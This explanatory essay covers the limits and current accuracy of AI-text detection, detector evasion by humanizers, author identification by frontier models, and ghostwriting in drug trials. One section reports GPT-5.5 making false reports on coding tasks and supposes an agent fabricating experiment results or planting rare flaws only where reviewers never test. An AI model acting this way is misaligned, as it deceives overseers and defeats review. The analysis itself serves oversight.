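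This advantage also depends on having examples of the disguise. Zhai and colleagues note that training helps less if writers keep switching to methods the investigator hasn't seen. They tested software rather than people, and searching among 15 known candidates is easier than the search an investigator would usually face. AI systems can now also rewrite a text or imitate a particular author, with mixed success at evading stylometry.

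An investigator can also check whether someone has altered the style. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, which found that text from existing disguise software could be recognised with high accuracy. An investigator who found such alterations would have reason not to trust a stylistic match, or the lack of one. But this doesn't identify the writer, and the change may be innocent, as when a student runs their own essay through translation software. The student's drafts would help distinguish that from a bought essay, whereas another comparison of word frequencies might not.

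## What is the best that any detector could do?

Programs that compare writing styles all make mistakes. Better ones will presumably make fewer, but no detector that sees only the finished text can avoid them all, because the same words could have come from more than one source. Statisticians have an exact formula for the lowest error rate such a detector could achieve, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to telling AI writing from human writing.

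### How much two sources overlap

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human or an AI, and the detector has the exact probability that each source would produce each possible text. No real detector has nearly this much information. This ideal detector's best strategy is to choose whichever source was more likely to produce the text it is given. The table shows an invented case with only four possible essays.

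| Essay | Probability from the human source | Probability from the AI source | Best guess | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | Human | 5% |
| B | 30% | 20% | Human | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | AI | 10% |
| D | 10% | 40% | AI | 5% |

The detector labels essay A "human". The text comes from the AI source half the time, and that source produces A 10% of the time, so this label adds 5 percentage points to the error rate. The four contributions add up to 30%, which is the lowest error rate any detector can achieve.

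The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are. If *H*(*x*) and *A*(*x*) are the probabilities that the human and AI sources produce text *x*, then:

TV = ½ × the sum of |*H*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)| over every possible text *x*

In the example, TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. TV is also the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from any given group. Here that group is C and D, which the AI source produces 70% of the time and the human source 30%. A TV of 0 means the sources are identical, and 1 means they have no texts in common.

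On each text, the detector's error is half the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of any two numbers *a* and *b* is ½(*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|), and each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the smaller ones add up to 1 − TV. As Schnell shows, this gives:

smallest possible average error = ½(1 − TV)

The formula assumes that half the texts are AI-written. If only 1% are, a detector that labels every text human-written is wrong 1% of the time but catches no AI-written texts. Whatever the proportion of AI-written texts, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV.

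In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used this to put an upper limit on any detector's AUROC, which researchers on authorship verification call AUC. Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve, which here equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one.

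A useless detector's curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and its area is ½. No detector's curve can rise more than TV above that diagonal. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Smallest average error | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity with 1% false positives |
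|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.99 | 90% |

The last row uses an example from Sadasivan and colleagues. For a university to catch 90% of AI-written essays while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, the two sources can overlap by no more than 11%.

### What more text can do

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that these limits still leave room for detection when AI writing is close to human writing. A small difference in one observation can become a large one over many observations.

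Suppose an AI system puts a comma in 55% of its sentences and a human writer in 45%. From one sentence, a detector can do no better than guess "AI" if there is a comma and "human" if there isn't, and it will be wrong 45% of the time. Given many sentences, it can guess "AI" if more than half have commas, and toss a coin if exactly half do. If the sentences are independent, the error rate falls quickly as their number grows.

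| Sentences | Average number with commas (AI) | Average number with commas (human) | Smallest average error | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 38% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 16% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | under 0.1% | over 0.998 |

With 100 sentences, the averages are 10 apart, while the count in a single text typically varies by about 5. With 1,000 sentences, the averages are 100 apart, and the count varies by only about 16. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of sentences, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

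Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this works for any two sources that aren't identical, given enough independent samples. The number needed is at most roughly proportional to 1/TV². If the comma rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, half as far apart, it would take 400 sentences rather than 100 to reduce the error to 16%. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) adds that detection takes more sentences when some of the AI's sentences are just like human ones. If half of them are, TV per sentence is halved, so a detector may need four times as many sentences.

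They also treat the AUROC bound as the best detector's score, but the best detector can score lower. For one sentence in the comma example, the bound is 0.595 and the best detector scores 0.55. This doesn't change their conclusion, because the best detector's AUROC is always at least ½ + TV/2, which also approaches 1 as TV does.

The two results are consistent because they apply the same formula to different observations. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to a thousand sentences as well as to one, but the total variation distance is much larger for the thousand. The two groups disagree about how much independent text a detector can expect to get in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind a Twitter account with many posts. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in the same document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

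### When the writer is unknown

If 100 sentences were all copies of the first, they would provide no more evidence than one, and the error would stay at 45%. Real sentences are less closely related. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to texts made up of independent topics, where sentences on the same topic depend on one another. Detection is still possible, but it takes more text.

This doesn't help when something affects every sentence, such as who the writer is. Suppose that the share of a person's sentences that contain commas follows a bell curve around 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the AI's rate varies just as much around 55%, depending on the prompt. A detector could measure the underlying rate almost exactly from a very long essay. But many people have rates near 55% and many prompts produce rates near 45%, so a detector that relied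 on commas would be wrong about 31% of the time, however long the essay was. To do better, it would need other features or the student's earlier work.

A university is in this position whenever it checks a single essay without knowing how that student normally writes. Garland (2026) calculates the resulting limits in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Suppose that for 10% of students, the total variation distance between their essays and the AI's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead caps the false-positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

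Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and 0.05 is a very small distance for a whole essay. In the first comma example, where the rates were fixed, TV was 0.10 for one sentence and 0.68 for 100. But the distance depends on the assignment, and Garland expects more overlap when students summarise an article in 500 words than when they relate a theory to their own experience.

Editing can also remove a difference completely. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, allowed for many possible human writers, words that depend on the words just before them, and edits that replace some of the AI's words at random positions. They found that if the edits can make the AI's writing match that of any one of the human writers, no amount of text is enough to detect it reliably. Otherwise, the best test's errors shrink towards zero as the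 text gets longer.

In the comma example with fixed rates, replacing a random 18% of the AI's sentences with comma-free ones would lower its comma rate from 55% to 45%. An editor who replaced only sentences with commas could get the same reduction by changing about 10 of every 100 sentences. Even when detection is possible in principle, Li and colleagues' test requires the checker to know the range of human writers and the amount of editing, which a real checker usually doesn't know.

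The difference between AI and human writing also has to stay the same. Developers replace their models, students change their prompts, and people pick up habits from the AI writing they read. If a new model puts commas in 45% of its sentences, a detector built for the old one will classify almost every 1,000-sentence text from the new model as human. It will make this error more consistently as the texts get longer.

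### Has AI writing become too close to human writing?

None of these formulas gives the actual TV between people and any current model. A detector could have zero error only if the two sources had no possible text in common, but an imperfect detector could still be wrong only once in a million texts. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, calls perfect detection mathematically impossible, arguing that training makes a language model's writing converge on human writing. That convergence is assumed, not proved, and training on human ratings can also move a chatbot's writing away from how people usually write.

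Direct evidence is thin because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV fell as models got larger, but they used artificial three-word texts and versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. Grouping can only hide differences between sources, so the true TV could be much larger.

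Chakraborty and colleagues' estimates, by contrast, are probably too high. They calculated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But they used only about 500 passages from each source. Most six-word sequences would appear just once in a sample that small, so even two samples of human writing would seem to have little in common.

It is easier to prove that a difference exists than that it has disappeared. As Garland points out, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on a balanced test shows that TV is at least 0.8 for the texts in that test. One that is right 50% of the time doesn't show that there is no difference, because a better classifier might still find one.

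*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes one difference between human and machine text that can remain even if a model predicts human writing well. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software running it usually discards the least likely ones before choosing. Typical settings would exclude 8–18% of the choices human writers made. Looser settings exclude fewer and make the text harder to detect, so someone who controls the settings can reduce this difference.

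Strictly speaking, TV may already be close to 1. Language models choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which are computed entirely from a short starting value called a seed, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of the texts a person might write. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector can't exploit this without knowing the seed. They prove that for any detector that runs in a practical amount of time, the limit is almost the same as if the numbers were truly random.

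### Correctness, habits and rare flaws

These limits apply to identifying who or what wrote a text from the text alone. More evidence, such as a watermark or the author's answers to questions, can make the sources easier to tell apart. The limits don't apply to checking whether the text is correct. Suppose a mathematician and an AI system produced exactly the same mixture of valid and invalid proofs in Lean. TV would be 0, so nobody could do better than guess which of them wrote a given proof. Lean's kernel would still reject the invalid ones, because a formal proof's validity depends only on what is written in it.

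But the same formula does limit checks of correctness that depend on facts outside the text. An AI agent that ran an experiment and one that made up the results could submit identical reports. Even the best expert couldn't tell them apart by reading, though the experiment's logs might show which agent ran it.

Examining many pieces of work can reveal a system's habits. GPT-5.5 makes false reports in 29% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks, so 20 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one false report. A reviewer can find such reports by checking whether the code works.

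A rare flaw is much harder to find this way. Suppose one system always produces sound work, while another plants a flaw in one of every 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who recognises the flaw on sight examines 1,000 outputs from one of the systems, without knowing which. If they came from the bad system, there is still a 90% chance that none has the flaw. TV is therefore only about 0.095, and the reviewer's smallest possible average error is 45%, the same as when guessing from the comma in one sentence. The reviewer would need to examine about 30,000 outputs from the bad system to have a 95% chance of seeing a flawed one.

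If the system plants the flaw only in situations that the reviewer never tests, the reviewer won't find it, however many outputs they check. Even a reviewer who knows that a system habitually plants flaws, say in 1% of its code changes, still has to find out which changes are faulty.

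## How well is AI-written text detected now?

Since 2023, detectors have become very accurate on text that an AI writes from a plain request, which means such text can't overlap much with human writing, at least for the kinds of text tested. They miss more AI text when someone asks the AI to imitate a particular author. Their verdicts are hardest to use when AI has reworked something a person wrote, because people disagree about what the right verdict is.

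### Three kinds of detector

Many early detectors measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The detector gives the text to a language model, which works out how probable each word was, given the words before it. If the probabilities of the *n* words are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = the *n*th root of 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

Suppose a language model assigns the four words of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. These multiply to one sixteenth, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the text has a perplexity of 2, the same as if each word had been one of two equally likely options. A text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. The detector flags texts with low perplexity because language models tend to produce probable words.

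In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native writers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by native speakers. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language rely more on common words and phrases, which makes their text more predictable and so lowers its perplexity. Writers still quote this figure as if it described today's detectors. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (November 2026) uses it to argue that detection is unreliable, along with a 2023 test in which none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy.

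Newer detectors mistake far fewer human texts for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, measured false positives on 9,687 English texts by people. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. The 657 essays by English learners in their collection should be among those texts, because the researchers removed texts in other languages and web pages that might contain machine-written passages, and the essays are neither. A false-positive rate near 61% would have produced hundreds of flags on these essays, although they differ from the ones Liang used, so this doesn't repeat that experiment.

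Perplexity has become a less reliable sign of AI writing. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested two perplexity-based detectors on US federal agency texts that 2026 models had rewritten. The AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, which means that when a human text was compared with an AI text, the detectors usually rated the human one as more likely to be AI. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li found that several freely available detectors, including some based on perplexity, did poorly on subjects and models that were new to them.

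Another approach is to train a classifier on many human and AI texts. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram explain in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that most such texts are too easy to teach it much. Human reviews are often much alike, and AI text often contains giveaways such as too many uses of "delve". Once the classifier has learned this from a few examples, more of the same don't help. Pangram therefore uses hard-negative mining, which means looking for human texts that the classifier gets wrong:

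1. Train the classifier on a first set of human and AI texts.
2. Run it on a much larger collection of human texts and pick out those it wrongly flags.
3. Add these to the training set and train it again.
4. Repeat until few mistakes remain.

This directly reduces false positives, but it can only correct mistakes on the kinds of writing in the collection.

The simplest approach is to give the text to a general-purpose frontier model and ask who wrote it. In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, after people accused the story's author of using AI. Many people mocked the magazine. The author was cleared of misconduct, and the story later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months too early in using this method.

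All three approaches work without the AI developer's help, unlike watermarks, which a developer hides in a model's output.

### Readers who know what AI writing looks like

At Reading, markers of real exams flagged very few of GPT-4's answers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested how well people who know AI well can detect its writing when they are looking for it. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI write a counterpart to each, with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers judged the articles in five batches of 60. They knew that some were by AI, but never learned which of their answers were wrong.

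Four readers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, did little better than guessing on the first batch. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Across all five batches, the majority vote of these five mislabeled one of the 300 articles, an AI article labeled as human.

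The table compares their vote with the results of four programs on three of the batches. A humanizer is a program or prompt that rewrites AI text to make it seem human-written. OpenAI's most advanced model at the time was o1-pro.

| Detector | GPT-4o articles caught | o1-pro articles caught | Humanized o1-pro articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five frequent AI users | 100% | 97% | 100% |
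| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars, which uses perplexity | 100% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 100% | 57% | 7% |

The vote was much more reliable than some of the five readers. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. This reader relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's writing. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

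The frequent users knew which words AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised its formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", whereas AI varies it with "notes" and "explains". The other readers treated any unusual word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a person, though people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. Experience helped the frequent users by teaching them what AI writing looks like, even though nobody had trained them for the test.

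### Plain requests and imitations

Most schools can't afford five experienced readers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Four AI models each wrote a matching version of every passage. The table shows the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI.

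| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector flagged almost every text as AI-written, so it missed very few AI passages. Its developers had trained it on the output of the much older GPT-2, so this is a severe case of domain shift. Originality.ai's high miss rate came mostly from the choice of threshold. When Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of any model's passages. This test favours the detector because they chose the thresholds using the same texts they tested it on.

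One study suggests that an institution should first decide what false-positive rate it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that rate. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without missing many more AI passages. It also caught most AI passages that the humanizer StealthGPT had rewritten, while GPTZero missed about half or more of these in most genres.

The AI passages in this test followed the content and structure of human ones, but nobody had asked the AI to imitate a particular author's style. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this kind of imitation in July 2026. Its researchers gathered 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. They showed each of three AI models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They then gave the same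 model a short, plain request for a piece on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI, plain request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

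The models and topics were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the request and the five sample passages. The researchers counted verdicts of "mixed" as failures because no passage had two authors. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

These detectors evidently depend a good deal on a chatbot's default style. Scientific writing may be hardest to classify because its conventions leave less room for that style to show. The imitations were also a mild form of evasion, because the models didn't receive the detectors' results or revise their text in response, as an adaptive generator would.

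### Better models are better detectors

Desai and colleagues tested frontier models as detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They prompted each model to quote telling passages, explain its reasoning and estimate how much of the writing came from AI. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 both detected about 97% of entirely AI-written texts, with the near-zero false-positive rates given above.

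Bradley Emi of Pangram is one of the paper's authors, another works at Google DeepMind, and Pangram and Google both supported the research. Pangram has no obvious interest in showing that a general-purpose model can match its product, and one such model, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs less than a tenth as much to run. In September 2026, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI also found that frontier models could compete with commercial detectors. Pangram's involvement matters more where the researchers used its labels as the standard. On 1,000 news articles from November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78% of those that Pangram labelled as AI, and nobody knows which detector was right about the rest.

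Detection has improved fast. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, from 2024 to 2026, on a smaller sample of 860 documents. Each model had to decide whether a person or an AI had written the prose, and which had come up with the ideas. There are four combinations, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 25%. GPT-4o from 2024 scored 27%, GPT-5.2 from 2025 scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 scored 91%.

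Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. So the best detectors improved over the same years as AI writing, although many people had expected better generators to make detection harder.

Greater general ability may be only part of the reason newer models detect AI-written text better. They have also been trained on much more AI writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026. Models also keep recognisable habits from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts by two models newer than itself. But it did not name the exact version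 of any of the 24 models from 2026.

We also can't infer from the correlation how well a weak detector would recognise text from a much stronger generator. Most of the documents came from existing datasets, so the newest detectors were usually tested on text from older models. The weaker detectors did worse on the same documents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged 2.2% of the English human texts, about 200 times the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. Nobody had trained these generators to avoid detection. A chatbot's usual style is a by-product of training it to be helpful, which may be why the style has stayed easy to recognise as the models have improved.

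### Whose ideas, and whose words?

A student can take an argument from a chatbot and write it up alone, or have a chatbot write up the student's own argument. Desai and colleagues distinguish a document's ideas from its prose. The ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events of a story and their order, and the prose is the wording. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the 860 documents, correctly judged the source of each.

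| Ideas from | Prose from | Judged the ideas correctly | Judged the prose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Person | 98% | 100% |
| AI | AI | 89% | 97% |
| Person | AI | 99% | 81% |

The second row is the least certain because it rests on 50 short stories from one dataset. Other strong models were much worse at recognising the AI's ideas in those stories. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 64% of them and Gemini 4 Argon about 30%.

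The wording of the question also matters. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Sol attributed the ideas in 23% of human texts to AI when asked a bare question, but only 2% when the prompt included definitions and asked for structured reasoning about both ideas and prose. A teacher who just pastes in an essay and asks whether AI thought of it could therefore accuse many more honest students.

The 81% in the last row depends partly on how the datasets define AI prose. They count any human text that has passed through a language model, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Labeling such a text human counts as an error, though many teachers would agree with the label. Pangram applies the AI-assisted label only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on these texts.

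### Naming the person

Frontier models can also sometimes name the person who wrote a text, without a list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing. The strongest evidence comes from a study that used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Given one review at a time, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the study alone.

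The model found the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there in that time. The model's stated confidence was also a useful guide. Across the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more.

The models identify authors from subject matter as well as style. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only five keywords and had to guess who worked on the topic, it could name one of the authors for 12% of 34 recent research papers. It could do so for 53% with the title and abstract, and for 76% when it had the full text and was asked to name the author. Having another AI disguise the style also lowered accuracy less on papers than on most other texts. On a set of private reviews, disguise lowered accuracy from about 41% to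 15%.

A model can identify an author this way only if its training data includes their writing, which takes the place of a reference sample. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it had rated as unfamiliar, but it named the correct reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it had rated most familiar. This is a serious threat to anonymous reviewers and whistleblowers who have published a lot under their own names. It is much less useful to teachers, because few students have written enough in public for a model to identify them.

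### When AI has edited a person's work

Despite these results, some universities have decided against using detectors. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It calculated that Turnitin's reported false-positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrong flags on the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. At the rate Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, the same number of papers would produce about eight. But that rate applies to people who wrote without AI, and many students now use AI in ways their teachers allow.

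Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half were from 2013–2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract and write a new one from the body of the paper. The table shows how often two commercial detectors flagged the older abstracts and the AI versions of them.

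| Version of the 2013–2015 abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original rewritten by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 84% |

These numbers are consistent with the other studies. The detectors made no mistakes on unedited human writing and caught most of the new abstracts. The disagreement is about the rewritten abstracts in the middle row. Karr and colleagues treat the rewriting as a stand-in for permitted help with language, so they regard these flags as a danger to honest writers. But their prompt told the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like", which goes far beyond correcting grammar. They acknowledge this, and didn't test grammar corrections separately. Desai and colleagues included abstracts from this study in their own collection, but they count the rewritten ones as AI prose, so they treat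 a flag as correct.

The detectors also flagged 15% (Pangram) and 9% (GPTZero) of the original abstracts from 2023–2025. Pangram flagged 27% in theology but 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warn that detectors may treat some subjects unfairly. It seems at least as likely that some of the abstracts' authors had used AI. Neither detector flagged any theology or political science abstracts from 2013–2015, when those fields presumably used long words too.

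Whether a detector's flag is correct depends on the university's rules about AI. Suppose that in a class of 1,000 students, 600 write without AI, 300 write their own essays and have AI rewrite them, and 100 have AI do all the writing. If Pangram's rates for the older abstracts applied, it would flag none of the first group, 193 of the second and 97 of the third. If the university bans all use of AI, all 290 flags are correct. If it allows AI editing, only the 97 in the third group are correct, and a more accurate detector of AI prose would flag even more students who had followed the rules.

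A disciplinary panel also needs evidence that the student can examine and answer. Text matching can supply that, but an AI detector usually provides only a score. Frontier models can give reasons and quote passages, but their explanations show why the text resembles AI writing, not how the student produced it. Desai and colleagues compared explanations from different models and found that they mostly cited the same evidence but often differed on which piece was decisive.

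Students who want to cheat can also pay for a humanizer. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. Pangram had held up well against StealthGPT a year earlier, so a detector's performance against one humanizer is a poor guide to its performance against another. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate, so a student who submits one risks handing in errors. In the invented class, if all 100 students who had AI do the writing also used this humanizer, Pangram would flag one or two of them, but it would still flag 193 of those who had AI rewrite their own work. Karr and colleagues therefore want universities to look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work before punishing anyone.

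## When has evidence about how the work was made succeeded?

Process evidence is evidence about how someone made a work, such as drafts, revision histories and a student's own explanation. The clearest record of what it can do comes from medicine, where drug companies paid professional writers to produce journal articles that academics then signed. The finished articles gave editors little reason for suspicion, and outsiders learned how common the practice was from documents written for other purposes.

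### Ghost authors in drug trials

In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) compared the protocols of 44 drug-company trials, the plans written before patients were enrolled, with the articles that reported the results. Two Danish ethics committees had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted someone as a ghost author if they had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the article but were named neither as an author nor in the acknowledgments.

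Of the 44 trials, 33 (75%) had ghost authors. The figure rose to 91% when the count included people who were thanked in the article but should have been listed as authors. Two earlier surveys had asked authors directly and found rates of 13% and 11%. Reluctance to admit ghost authorship probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because those surveys covered other kinds of article.

In 31 trials the ghost authors were statisticians, so the study mostly uncovered hidden analysts and is weaker evidence about hidden writers. It also relied on inference. In 26 protocols the company said it would analyse the data or write up the results, yet only three of the 44 articles had a statistician among the authors. Gøtzsche and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was done by company employees who had other job titles and were named in the articles. The evidence was more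 direct for five protocols that named the company employee who wrote them. None of the five employees was named in the published article, although one protocol had promised its writer authorship.

Lawsuits over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, exposed who had written papers about the drug. Ross and colleagues (2008) searched the court documents, most of them from 1996 to 2004, and found about 250 relevant to authorship. For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, sometimes with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the paper, hired a company to write it and offered an academic a fee to sign it, often as sole author. The researchers also examined 96 published articles. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of the 72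 reviews disclosed Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

One researcher read all the documents, and colleagues checked a selection. A writer in The Rheumatologist later searched the same database and confirmed several examples of ghostwriting, but found no support for some of the accusations. One accused author's name appeared in only one document, in which a stranger asking a different drug company for a grant had cited one of the author's articles. The writer could discover this only because the documents were public.

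In another case, a lawsuit made public Pfizer's internal list of publications about the antidepressant Zoloft. According to *A portrait of commissioned literature*, the list showed that communication companies hired by Pfizer had managed between 18% and 40% of the articles about the drug. Court files cover only companies that were sued. The review also calls all such estimates old, and the present rate is unknown.

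Journals can find out how a trial was conducted without a lawsuit by asking for its protocol. In *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) used protocols supplied by The Lancet to study the 69 industry-sponsored trials it had published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of the trials.

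A reader can occasionally suspect a ghostwriter from the article alone, but only if they know the author's abilities. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche recalls single-author papers with statistics far beyond the author's ability. Similarly, a marker has to know a student's usual work to see that an essay is too good.

Finding a ghost author is a reason to check an article more closely, because commercial funding is associated with more favourable conclusions. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of recommending the experimental drug were 5.3 times higher in trials with for-profit funding, even after allowing for how well the drug had worked. But a ghost author doesn't show that a particular article is wrong, and checking whether it was honest takes further evidence, which the same lawsuits sometimes supplied. *Reporting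 mortality findings in trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer disease* (2008) used the litigation documents to examine how Merck had presented deaths among trial patients.

### Questioning the student

A university can't search a student's correspondence as a court can, but it can question the student. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. An examiner can pursue a weak answer or ask the student to apply the argument to a new example, whereas a detector has only the essay. The lower bound on error still applies, but it now depends on how much the answers of students who wrote their own essays differ from those of students who didn't, and the examiner can choose questions that widen the difference.

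Suppose students who wrote their own essays can answer a probing question about them 90% of the time, and students who bought theirs 30% of the time. If half the essays are bought, an examiner who asks one question will have an error rate of at least 20%. Asking five independent questions and passing students who get at least four right reduces it to about 6%, but still fails 8% of the honest students. If only 4% of essays are bought, about two-thirds of the students who fail under that rule will have written their own. If half the essays are bought but the buyers study them until they can answer 80% of the questions, the lowest possible error rate with five questions rises to 37%.

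An oral examination tests understanding, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote the essay. A student who bought an essay can pass by learning it thoroughly, and one who wrote their own may fail because they freeze or forget. If the aim of the course is understanding, testing for that may be enough.

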